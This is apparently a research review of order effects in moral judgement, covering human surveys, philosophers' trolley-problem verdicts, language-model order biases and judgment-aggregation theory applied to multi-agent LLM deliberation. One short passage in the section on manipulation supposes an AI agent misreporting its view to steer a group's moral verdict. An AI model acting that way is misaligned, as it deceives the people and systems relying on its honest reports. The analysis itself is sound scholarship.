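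Reasoning reduced some of the biases but did not remove them all. Sonnet 4.5's total yes-no bias shrank by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly reduce the word effect. As reasoning increased, Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Its total yes-no bias stayed almost the same, and position accounted for a larger share of it.

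The models seemed to have underlying views that these biases obscured. When they stated a decision in their own words, without any listed options, their decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with their separately measured stances. But Huang asked about familiar dilemmas, each in isolation. After a debate, the arguments in the transcript might make a case clearer for the judge or bring it closer to a tie.

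### The same tests with people

Human judges also chose inconsistently on about 33% of the harder pairs of answers when Feng and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were somewhat more consistent.

In moral ratings, some evidence suggests that order affects models more. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repeat experiments from 2019. In one, a man and a woman both do something typical of an occupation, such as putting out a fire. Person X says that the man is more likely than the woman to be a firefighter. Participants then rate how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement is.

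The models' ratings changed depending on whether the man or the woman came first, while the human ratings showed no such effect. The order may still have affected people, because their ratings varied more, which could hide a small shift. In a similar scenario about doctors, Claude gave the lowest possible rating on all four measures in 99.5% of its responses. When ratings vary this little, even a tiny shift can be statistically detectable.

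A later version of the doctor scenario also changed both the order and the wording at once. When the man came first, Person X called him more likely to be a doctor, and when the woman came first, Person X called her less likely to be one. The two claims are equivalent, but a difference in ratings could come from either change.

Question order did affect people in a separate task, in which Vitali and Banaji asked models and people to estimate the probability that a man or a woman who had performed surgery was a doctor. Both gave different estimates depending on whether a question about how common surgery is among doctors and nurses came before or after the other questions, but the difference was larger for the models.

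## How an earlier question changes the answer to a later one

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore, then president and vice president, were honest and trustworthy. It asked half the respondents about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) gives the results.

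| | "Honest" when rated first | "Honest" when rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gore's lead | 18 points | 3 points |

In the poll, respondents' own first answers, or simply having thought about the first question, changed what they said next, even though nobody was following another speaker. A language model that answers several questions in one conversation is in a similar position, because its earlier answers are part of the input for the next one.

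### Carrying an answer over and striving for consistency

One explanation is that some people repeat their first answer when they reach the second question. Suppose 40% of respondents do this, and the rest answer each question as they would have if it had come first. Gore's rating when the question about him came second would then be 40% of Clinton's 50% plus 60% of Gore's own 68%, which is 60.8%. Clinton's would be 57.2%. These are close to the 60% and 57% that Gallup found.

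Repetition fits this poll well but does not fit other data. If it were the whole explanation, the shifts would be largest where the two first-place ratings were furthest apart. Kang cites a study by Wang and others of 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys, which found almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.04).

The other explanation is that people try to be consistent. Someone who has just called Clinton dishonest may feel that fairness requires holding Gore to the same standard. Unlike simple repetition, this effect depends on seeing the two questions as alike, so a good reason for treating them differently should weaken it.

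Consistency is usually a virtue in moral judgement, since similar cases deserve similar verdicts. But it doesn't determine which case should set the standard for the other. If people keep their answer to the first case and adjust their answer to the second to match, the standard depends on which case came first.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

The best-known moral example uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar and reject pushing the person.

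In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman presented cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of about the same size in all three. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they looked for a kind of expertise that would protect against the effect, recruiting 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

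Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. In Drop, pulling a lever drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants used a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People rated diverting the boxcar (Switch) as mildly good on average when they judged it first, but slightly bad when they had just judged a harsher case. Ratings of Push changed much less. About 45% of people rated Push and Switch identically when Push came first, but only 24% did when Switch came first.

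Order effects were not significantly smaller among philosophers than among the other participants. Of the 99 philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose only from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the two groups may be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected by the order.

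Encouraging participants to reflect did not reduce the order effect either. Half of them were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took about twice as long as the rest and gave the two cases identical ratings less often, but were just as influenced by the order. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later research has confirmed these findings about experts.

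Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants to choose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% gambled when the first question described the outcomes as deaths, compared with 32% when it described equivalent outcomes as lives saved. Participants then answered a similar question with the opposite wording, and their choices were closer to an even split. An earlier answer can therefore partly offset the effect of wording, so it is hard to say whether the first or second position gives the "unbiased" answer.

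### From cases to principles

A change in one verdict would matter more if it also changed the principle people use for later cases. One such principle is the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. This would explain why pushing the person is worse than diverting the boxcar.

The first study asked about this doctrine after all the cases (Schwitzgebel, 2012, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*). Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch before Push endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The participants also judged a pair of cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who happens not to, in varying order. The doctrine was endorsed by 70% of philosophers when the order of both pairs encouraged people to distinguish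 between the cases, and by 28% when it encouraged people to treat them alike. Even among ethicists with doctorates, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel thinks many philosophers chose a principle afterwards to justify verdicts that the order had influenced. In the comments on the post, Jeremy Pierce objected that deriving principles from judgements about cases is a respectable way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that the method has a problem if the judgements depend on something the philosophers themselves would not accept as a reason.

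Another defence is that the first case may teach people something, so their judgement of the second can reasonably differ from the one they would have made without it. Considering Push first, for instance, might make someone notice that diverting the boxcar is also an act of killing. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that using order effects to discredit intuitions leads to an untenable conclusion.

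Learning could explain why people judge Switch more harshly after Push. It explains the difference in principles less well, because everyone had seen all the cases before answering that question. If people had only learned from the cases, the order should not have mattered.

But the difference in principles did not replicate. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. For this sample as a whole, the uncertainty range rules out an effect as large as the original 16 points. The studies differed in several ways, however, and only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original and said they didn't know about the earlier research. Their endorsement rates were 55% and 54% in the two orders, but a real effect could easily go undetected in a group that small. There is good evidence that order changes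 people's verdicts on cases, but much weaker evidence that it changes the principles they endorse afterwards.

Not every earlier task has a lasting effect. One study reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after solving puzzles designed to encourage reflection. The replication record in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, from FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists two failed attempts to repeat the result.

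### When the second verdict moves away from the first

Carrying over an earlier answer and trying to be consistent both make the second verdict more like the first. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making (2025)* found an apparent exception in five experiments in which 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training, acted as judges or jurors.

In the first experiment, a hospital patient wanted to end his life there so that doctors could transplant his organs to two people who would otherwise die. He had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. In the second experiment, starving sailors on a lifeboat killed and ate a crewmate. They drew lots and the captain lost in one version, while in the other the captain and the mate killed the sleeping apprentice.

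| Decision | When the case came first | When the case came second |
|---|---|---|
| Permit the request, multiple sclerosis | 62% | 39% |
| Permit the request, depression | 21% | 9% |
| Convict the sailors who drew lots | 37% | 48% |
| Convict the sailors who killed the apprentice | 71% | 82% |

Most people supported the patient with multiple sclerosis when his case came first, but most opposed him when it followed the depression case. That resembles the effect of Push on Switch. In the apprentice case the effect was the opposite, and people judged the killers more harshly after a more sympathetic case. The increase in convictions in the second experiment could be due to chance, but a third experiment found a larger one, from 71% to 92%.

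The paper suggests that seeing the sailors draw lots in the first case may help people notice something they would otherwise overlook, that there was a fairer way to choose a victim than killing the apprentice. But when a prosecutor simply mentioned drawing lots, the conviction rate rose only to 75%, which was not a statistically significant increase. A more vivid speech about a real shipwreck also failed to reproduce the effect. Deciding an earlier case may therefore influence later verdicts in a way that reading about its main lesson does not.

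A simpler explanation may be that people became stricter after making one decision, since they judged all four cases in the table more harshly when those cases came second. Placing an unrelated case first would test this. Such an effect can't be a general rule about moral judgement, however, because people judged Push slightly less harshly when it came second.

Whatever the cause, people have limited insight into the effect. In the second experiment, 61% said the first case had not influenced their decision about the other.

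### The QQ equality

These mechanisms are hard to distinguish by looking only at how much each answer changes. The QQ, or quantum question, equality offers another test. It compares how often people answer yes to one question and no to the other:

*q* = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first)

The equality holds when *q* is zero. In the Gallup poll, 22.1% of people gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 22.5% did in the other, although the ratings moved by up to eight points. Wang and others found that the equality holds approximately across the 72 datasets.

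Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement. In that model, answering a question changes the state that produces the next answer, much as measuring a particle changes its state. The model does not require quantum physics in the brain. Kang proves that ordinary repetition can also satisfy the equality.

The 40% of people who repeat their first answer never give two different answers. The other 60% give their own opinions, which differ equally often whichever question comes first. The share of people whose two answers differ is therefore the same in both orders, even though the ratings shift.

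The equality fails when people repeat one answer more often than the other. Suppose people repeat a "yes" 60% of the time but a "no" only 20% of the time, and otherwise answer the second question independently of the first. Using the ratings Gallup found for each man when he came first, 34% of people would answer the two questions differently when Clinton came first, and 26% when Gore did. A violation can therefore be a clue to how an earlier answer influences a later one.

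### Kang's audit

Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights. Ten of the 18 question pairs came from historical surveys, three had changed names to check for memorised results, and five were new.

The program asked the first question and read the probabilities that the model assigned to the two permitted answers. It then created two versions of the conversation, one for each answer, and asked the second question in both. It multiplied the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer that followed it to get the probability of each pair. The program repeated this with the questions in reverse order. For the survey questions, which labelled the answers A and B, it also swapped the labels.

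Order sometimes changed an answer almost completely. On one of the new questions, the probability of "yes" was 99 percentage points higher when the question came second than when it came first. Kang counted the equality as satisfied if *q* was within 0.02 of zero, and 13 of the 18 pairs violated it.

Kang still could not identify the mechanism, mainly because the model's answers were too close to deterministic. On 17 of the 18 pairs, it gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. Prompting it to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll helped little, since seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still near-deterministic.

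If 60% of people say yes, their answers show how opinions vary, but a model that always says yes gives almost no such information. If the model answers yes to both questions in one order and changes one answer in the other order, *q* becomes 1 or −1 instead of 0. That single reversal could come from lopsided repetition, the wording, or something else.

Exchanging the labels A and B also changed whether the equality held for four of the 13 pairs that used them. For another pair, *q* was −0.56 with one assignment of labels and 0.92 with the other, so the average, 0.18, is far from both.

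Kang concludes that an experimenter should check that the answers vary enough before using the QQ equality to explain them. The audit shows that an earlier question can completely change a later answer in this model, but it covered only one small model and mostly survey questions.

### Other models that answer in sequence

Earlier answers can also be useful evidence for later ones. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models predict how real people had answered several survey questions, with all the questions in one prompt. A correct prediction about how important religion is to someone, for example, could help a model predict that person's view of same-sex marriage. They put the questions that seemed easiest first, and accuracy fell when they used a random order. But they also shuffled the example answers in the prompt, so the order of the questions may not explain the whole drop.

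An earlier answer helps here because it is evidence about the same person. In a moral deliberation, a verdict on one case may be just as informative about the next, or it may be a mistake that later answers repeat.

Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, adapted a laboratory experiment on moral choice in which people could spend money to reduce the strength of electric shocks to someone else. Eleven models kept an average of £0.36 when they made a single decision and £7.28 when they made a series of decisions. Nine of the models kept significantly more in the series, and two kept nothing in either format.

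This large change does not show that earlier choices made the models more selfish, because the wording of the question also changed. The single version asked what the model would choose to do, while the series asked how much it would spend "this trial", which might suggest saving some money for later. When Zhang, Yu and Liu added descriptions of the other person's hand moving under the shocks, the models kept £2.46 less on average than in a similar series without the descriptions. Isolating the effect of earlier answers would have required assigning different first choices and then asking an identical second question.

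Vitali and Banaji found a question-order effect in larger models, which is more direct evidence. But the effect was in probability estimates, and these are closer to factual predictions than to moral verdicts.

### Verdict first or explanation first

Even a request for one verdict and one explanation asks two questions in sequence. An explanation that follows the verdict can only justify it, so the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first and is already in the model's context when the model chooses.

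The 22.8% of verdicts that changed in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison came from four models judging 100 unedited Reddit posts each.

| Model | Verdicts that changed with the order | Posts with any disagreement in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 30% | 9.8% |

Rerun noise looks larger in the last column than it would in a comparison of two runs, because three runs have more chances to disagree. The most striking case is GPT-4.1, which was the most consistent model when the request stayed the same but changed about a fifth of its verdicts when the explanation came first.

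Explaining first also lowered the share of verdicts that put all the blame on one side, from 71.0% to 67.2%, while verdicts that blamed everyone or no one became more common. That drop of 3.8 percentage points is much smaller than the share of verdicts that changed, so many of the changes must have cancelled out in the totals.

Writing reasons first might produce more considered verdicts, or it might lead a model to list points for both sides and then split the blame. The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show which happened. In a wider test, four models that reason at length before answering also changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed, but that figure also covers changes other than the order of verdict and explanation.

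### Warm-up cases and sub-questions

Suppose a designer has three agents practise on the case of a doctor who lies to a patient to make money, before they judge the doctor who lied to a dying patient. The agents condemn the first lie, and might then condemn the kinder lie to be consistent, as people did with Switch after Push. Or the greedy doctor might make the kind doctor look better by comparison. In the human experiments, later verdicts sometimes moved towards an earlier one and sometimes away from it, so the designer can't safely predict the direction.

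Speaking first gives one agent an advantage, but a shared warm-up can push all the agents in the same direction, and a vote would then amplify the shift. If three people from the first legal experiment had voted independently, a majority would have granted the multiple sclerosis patient's request 68% of the time when it came first and 33% when it came second. The 23-point difference in individual decisions would have become a 35-point difference in group decisions.

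A sub-question may have a similar effect. If the agents first decide that the doctor's words were a lie, the word "lie" may make it harder to call them permissible. But answering that question could also help the agents notice what the doctor actually said. The closest evidence is the experiment on verdicts and explanations, although its explanations were written in the same response as the verdicts, whereas a sub-question is answered separately.

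These experiments show that an earlier case can change people's moral verdicts and that an earlier question can change models' survey answers. None followed a current model from a warm-up dilemma through a contested case to discussion with other agents, so they do not show how far the dilemma moves the model's verdict or whether the change survives the discussion. A direct test would give some groups only the contested case, others a related case first, and others an unrelated case first. Sub-questions would need separate tests, because their order can change a group's result even when every member's own answers stay the same.

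## When the order of sub-questions decides the group's answer

A group can reach the opposite verdict by voting on the same questions in a different order, even if no member changes its mind. Suppose the doctor who lied to the dying patient had once promised to answer the patient's questions honestly. Three agents agree that the lie was wrong (R) exactly when it broke a promise (P) and did avoidable harm (Q), but they disagree about the case.

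| | Broke a promise (P) | Did avoidable harm (Q) | Wrong (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers fit the shared rule that the lie was wrong if it broke a promise and did avoidable harm. The majority's answers break that rule because most agents say the lie broke a promise and most say it did avoidable harm, yet most also say it wasn't wrong.

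This pattern is known as the doctrinal paradox. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to it in the 1980s, in work on courts with several judges. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives an example in which a plaintiff should win if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both points, and the other two each accept a different one. The plaintiff wins if the judges vote on each point separately, but loses if they vote directly on the verdict.

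Using scores instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose each agent scores P and Q as 0 or 1 and multiplies the two scores to get a score for wrongness. The average scores are 0.67 for P, 0.67 for Q and 0.33 for wrongness, but multiplying the averages for P and Q gives 0.44 for wrongness. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes the same problem in expert panels, where the averages or medians of consistent estimates can be inconsistent with each other.

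### Six orders, two verdicts

If the agents vote on one question at a time and treat each decision as binding, the group accepts any answer that follows from its earlier decisions, even if a majority disagrees.

If the group starts with the promise and then considers the harm, a majority says yes both times. The group must then conclude that the lie was wrong, although two of its three members disagree. If the group starts with the verdict, it decides that the lie was not wrong. When it then finds that the doctor broke a promise, it must also conclude that the lie did no avoidable harm.

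| Order of questions | Decided by majority | Follows from earlier decisions | Group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | Promise broken, harm done | Wrong | Wrong |
| Q, P, R | Harm done, promise broken | Wrong | Wrong |
| P, R, Q | Promise broken, not wrong | No avoidable harm | Not wrong |
| R, P, Q | Not wrong, promise broken | No avoidable harm | Not wrong |
| Q, R, P | Harm done, not wrong | No broken promise | Not wrong |
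| R, Q, P | Not wrong, harm done | No broken promise | Not wrong |

In every order, the group overrules the majority on whichever question comes last. The group therefore condemns the doctor only when the verdict comes last, which happens in two of the six orders.

Each outcome also matches one agent's complete view. The top two orders give agent 1's view, the middle two give agent 2's, and the bottom two give agent 3's. Whoever chooses the order in effect chooses which agent the group will agree with, even though no agent has persuaded another.

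### List's model of path dependence

List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2004, turned this kind of example into a general theory. The model has three parts:

- *Initial dispositions.* For each proposition φ, δ(φ) = 1 if the agent would accept φ when considering it alone, and δ(φ) = 0 if not. The "agent" can be a group, and its disposition can be its majority vote.
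- *A decision path*, Ω, which is the order in which the agent considers the propositions.
- *Priority to the past.* If the propositions accepted so far entail φ, the agent accepts φ. If they entail its negation, ¬φ, the agent accepts ¬φ. Otherwise the agent follows its initial disposition.

The set of propositions that the agent has accepted by the end is M(δ, Ω). This set is always consistent, because the agent never accepts anything that contradicts an earlier decision. But it may depend on Ω, and List proves exactly when two paths can contradict each other:

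*There are paths Ω₁ and Ω₂ with φ in M(δ, Ω₁) and ¬φ in M(δ, Ω₂) if and only if δ is inconsistent with respect to φ.*

An agent is inconsistent with respect to φ if it is disposed to accept two sets of propositions, each consistent in itself, one of which entails φ and the other of which entails ¬φ. In the doctor's case, the group is disposed to accept P and Q, which together entail R, and also to accept ¬R.

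Inconsistency is enough for the order to decide the answer. If the agent begins with the set that entails φ, it accepts every member, because the members don't contradict each other, and must then accept φ. If it begins with the other set, it must accept ¬φ for the same reason.

The reverse also holds. An agent accepts φ only if it was already disposed to, or if φ follows from propositions it accepted earlier, which themselves trace back to its initial dispositions. So if one path leads the agent to accept φ and another leads it to accept ¬φ, it must have had initial dispositions supporting each.

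A single agent whose views on all the questions are consistent is not subject to path dependence. Each of the three agents in the doctor's case has consistent views, but the majority views are inconsistent with each other, so the group's answer can depend on the order of the questions.

### One agent with two lines of argument

List also gives an example with only one agent, who finds each of these claims plausible:

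- Young people should be free to decide what to do after school, and if so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces youth crime, and if so, it is justifiable.

If the agent considers freedom first, it concludes that national service is unjustifiable and has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. Starting with crime leads it to conclude that national service is justifiable and give up the claim about freedom. The agent has the same initial dispositions in both cases, and both arguments are valid.

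*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses this idea to explain why wording affects choices. Its main example is Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, which used the same kind of choice that Schwitzgebel and Cushman later gave to philosophers. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of participants chose to save some people for certain, but when the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% gambled on saving everyone.

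Gold and List suggest that many people accept two principles that conflict in this case: that it isn't worth the risk of saving nobody, and that it is unacceptable to consign some people to certain death. When the options are described as lives saved, people think of the first principle and choose the safe option, but when they are described as deaths, people think of the second and choose the gamble. People stop considering the problem once they have chosen, so they may never notice the conflict.

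This explanation works only if people's dispositions are inconsistent with respect to the choice (a logical condition) and the two wordings lead them to consider the principles in different orders (an empirical condition). Gold and List prove when the logical condition holds but leave the empirical one to further research. The original experiment can't settle it, because different people saw each wording.

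If they are right, a case description may partly set the agenda even when nobody has written one. An agent might think first about duties if the description opens with the doctor's promise, or about harm if it opens with the patient's distress.

### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

It might seem that a better rule than majority voting would solve the problem. List proves that no rule always avoids it if the rule meets these conditions:

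- It works for any combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives every member equal weight (anonymity).
- It always leads to an answer on every question.

List also assumes that the group applies the same rule to each proposition separately. Combined with the assumption that members have equal weight, this means the rule can depend only on how many members accept a proposition.

The doctor's case proves the result for three members. P, Q and ¬R each have two supporters, so the rule must either accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the rule rejects all three and still answers every question, it accepts ¬P, ¬Q and R, which is also inconsistent because R requires both P and Q. The group's dispositions are therefore inconsistent either way, so by List's first theorem, some change of order reverses a decision.

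For larger odd-numbered groups, List adds members in pairs. One member of each pair accepts P, Q and R and the other rejects all three, so the three counts stay equal. For even-numbered groups, he constructs a case in which R and ¬R have equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

The theorem doesn't mean that order matters in every case. Suppose three agents each answer P and Q by tossing a coin, and then work out R. Order matters only if one agent accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. This happens in 6 of 64 equally likely combinations, or about 9%. Changing the chance of a yes can raise this to at most about 13%, as long as all the answers to P and Q are independent and equally likely to be yes. But if a designer gives the agents fixed moral views, the same split could recur in every case of a certain type.

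### Reasons first or verdict first

In *Judgments aggregation by a sequential majority procedure*, Peleg and Zamir (2018) don't think the paradox is a serious problem if the questions have a natural order. They argue that judges in the contract case should decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it before they decide on liability. The order of the first two questions makes no difference.

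The sequential majority procedure combines majority voting with List's rule of priority to the past. It avoids the impossibility result because the group's answer to a question can depend on its earlier decisions as well as on the votes on that question. The votes behind those decisions have no further effect, so a narrow early decision is as binding as a unanimous one.

If the group decides the reasons first, its verdict follows from them, but most members may reject that verdict. If it decides the verdict first, it reaches the majority's conclusion but must then deny one of the reasons that most members accept. In the doctor's case, it denies the broken promise or the avoidable harm, whichever it decides last.

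If the sub-questions have correct answers, the choice also affects which mistakes a group makes. Suppose each of three agents is right about P and about Q 70% of the time each, independently.

| What the doctor's lie really did | Correct verdict, reasons first | Correct verdict, verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a promise and did avoidable harm | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 83% | 89% |
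| Neither | 95% | 98% |

A group that decides the reasons first catches more real wrongs but also condemns more innocent people than one that decides the verdict first. Which order a designer should choose depends on how common real wrongs are and whether missing one is worse than condemning an innocent person.

It may also be unclear which question is the reason and which is the verdict. In court, legal doctrine settles this by defining what liability requires, but moral reasoning often runs in both directions. For example, someone confident that the doctor did nothing wrong may treat this as evidence that the harm was unavoidable.

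### Overruling a unanimous view

Sequential voting can even overrule a view that everyone holds. In another of List's examples, a government of three ministers considers spending more on education, health and defence. Each minister opposes a different one of these increases and supports the other two. All three oppose higher taxes, but they agree that all three increases together would require a tax rise. If they vote on spending first, each increase passes by two votes to one, and the government must then raise taxes against every minister's wishes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise and later have to reject whichever spending increase comes last.

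Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) show in *Unanimity Overruled* that a group can't overrule a unanimous view this way when every conflict involves at most three propositions. In that case, overruling a view takes two earlier majority decisions. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that member, being consistent, must accept what follows from both decisions, so the overruled view wasn't unanimous. When a conflict involves four or more propositions, the majorities behind the earlier decisions may have no member in common.

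The doctor's case has three propositions if the group takes the rule about wrongness for granted, and four if it also votes on the rule. Suppose the group votes on the rule last, after deciding that the doctor broke a promise, that the lie did avoidable harm and that the lie was not wrong. It must then reject the rule, although all three agents believe it.

Voting on the rule first would prevent this, but Nehring and colleagues prove that for some sets of connected questions, no order protects every unanimous view.

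### Changing the questions

The person who sets the agenda can also change the group's answer by replacing one question with others. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central-bank chair who wants the board to predict inflation, although most members don't expect it. The chair replaces the question "Will prices rise?" with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth would lead to inflation. Different majorities say yes to each, and together the two answers imply that prices will rise.

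The same could happen in the doctor's case. Agent 1 might think that the lie broke a promise and was therefore wrong. Agent 2 might agree that breaking a promise would make the lie wrong, but deny that it broke one. Agent 3 might agree that it broke a promise, but deny that this made it wrong. Two of the three agents would then say that the lie wasn't wrong. But two would also say that it broke a promise, and two that breaking a promise would make it wrong, so asking only those two questions would imply that the lie was wrong.

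Dietrich also shows how a list of questions can hide a consensus. Suppose one agent thinks the doctor was only dishonest, another thinks the doctor was only careless, and a third thinks the doctor was only disrespectful. All three believe the doctor had at least one of these faults, but if they vote on each fault separately, they clear the doctor of each one by two votes to one.

Dietrich proves that, for almost every set of questions, a group can respect such hidden agreements, decide each question separately and always reach consistent answers only by adopting the same member's views every time. The exceptions are sets of at most two questions and sets whose propositions form a single scale, such as "at least slightly wrong", "at least moderately wrong" and "very wrong".

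### Two kinds of manipulation

One of the two ways List identifies to exploit path dependence is to choose the order in which the group decides the questions. A designer can put the verdict last to get the group to condemn the doctor, or anywhere else to get the opposite result, and could defend either order as a sensible way to organise the discussion.

The other is to misreport a view. Under the order P, Q, R, the group would normally conclude that the lie was wrong. Agent 3 thinks the lie did avoidable harm but was not wrong. If it votes that there was no avoidable harm, that answer wins two to one, and the group must conclude that the lie was not wrong. Agent 2 could get the same verdict by denying that the doctor broke a promise. Peleg and Zamir point out that a judge could do the same in the contract case.

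Agreeing on a fixed order therefore prevents only the first kind of manipulation. List proves that when order makes no difference, no single member can gain by misreporting, provided that extra support never counts against a proposition and members prefer outcomes closer to their own views.

An agent instructed to win a case for its assigned moral view would have a motive to misreport. Current models might not do so without prompting, since an agent would have to think several votes ahead and be willing to state something it doesn't accept.

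### Ways out and their costs

To escape path dependence, a group has to give up at least one of List's three conditions.

A group can drop the requirement to answer every question. If it accepts only unanimous views, the order of sub-questions makes no difference, but any member can block a decision. In the doctor's case, the agents would reach no decision on P, Q or R.

Requiring a large enough majority for each answer also rules out contradictory outcomes. With *m* questions that all differ in meaning, each answer needs support from more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the group, which is more than two-thirds for three questions and more than 90% for ten. Less than 1/*m* of the group then opposes each accepted answer, so at least one member accepts them all, and the answers are consistent because that member's views are.

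Even then, order can decide whether the group answers at all, which List calls weak path dependence. Suppose two of four agents accept both P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. P and Q each have 75% support, enough for the group to accept them, but the agents split evenly on R. The group must accept R if it comes last, but gives no verdict on it if it comes first.

The group can always give up equal weighting and adopt the views of one consistent member. Some simulated deliberations do something similar by letting a single judge model decide. The other agents' views then have no formal weight, though their arguments may still influence the judge.

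Excluding some combinations of members' views can stop order from affecting the group's answer. Order makes no difference to an odd-numbered group if its members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The member in the middle then agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that member's.

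The agents in the doctor's case can't line up this way. The votes on P and Q put agent 1 in the middle, but agent 1 would have to be at one end because no one else accepts R. If agent 3 rejected both reasons, the agents could line up as 1, 2, 3, and all six orders would give agent 2's verdict that the lie was not wrong.

A designer could ban the views that don't fit, but this would censor the agents. List suggests that members might instead come to agree on what their dispute is about, such as how much weight promises have, even if they still disagree about the answer.

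There is little evidence that discussion among models would bring this about. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviewed 1,980 discussions among five agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. A related measure, which tracks whether participants who share the same considerations also prefer the same policies, improved only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones.

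### Do language-model agents fit the model?

No published experiment seems to have varied the order in which model agents consider connected moral sub-questions while keeping each agent's own answers fixed. The two "wrong" and four "not wrong" outcomes in the doctor's case are therefore derived mathematically rather than measured in models. How well they describe an actual simulation depends on whether its agents meet the assumptions behind the derivation.

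One assumption is that earlier decisions bind the group. A program can enforce this by checking before each vote whether earlier decisions already settle the question. The check is trivial with only three questions, but Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, identify it as the slowest step in Peleg and Zamir's procedure and develop a faster version for some judgements about what must or may be true.

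Without such a program, agents may ignore earlier decisions. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), for example, five agents discuss health-insurance policy for twenty rounds before making a final decision. The setup adds each agent's message and stated preferences to the transcript but has no rule that makes them binding.

If a group instead gives priority to its latest decision, the result can reverse. Suppose the agents find that the doctor broke a promise and did avoidable harm, and then vote that the lie wasn't wrong. Under this rule they keep the verdict and revise one of the reasons, so the order that led to "wrong" now leads to "not wrong". They might instead leave the contradiction in place. Order would then have no effect, but the group's answers would be inconsistent.

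List's impossibility result also assumes that each member's views are consistent, but models' views often are not. In the experiment by Wasson and colleagues, many sets of choices about which of two acts was worse could not form a ranking. By List's first theorem, an agent with inconsistent views can be path-dependent even when it decides alone, so path dependence in a group of such agents can come from the individual members as well as from combining their views.

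The agents' views must also stay the same throughout. In Kang's audit of a small model, answering one question sometimes completely changed the answer to the next. If the group decides that the lie did avoidable harm and agent 2 comes to believe it as a result, agent 2 may then vote that the lie was wrong. The group would reach the same verdict as in List's model, but because agent 2 had actually changed its view.

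Discussion could also remove the disagreement that makes order matter. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that a group's final majority usually matched the answer its underlying model gave when asked directly, even when the agents started with different evidence and positions. If all three agents came to share the same view of the doctor's lie, every order would give the same verdict.

Flechtner found that model groups had only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, but that discussion spread the models' views further apart, while it brought human views closer together. So a split like the one over the doctor's lie may be rare among copies of one model but survive discussion when it occurs.

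## When the order of votes decides which option wins

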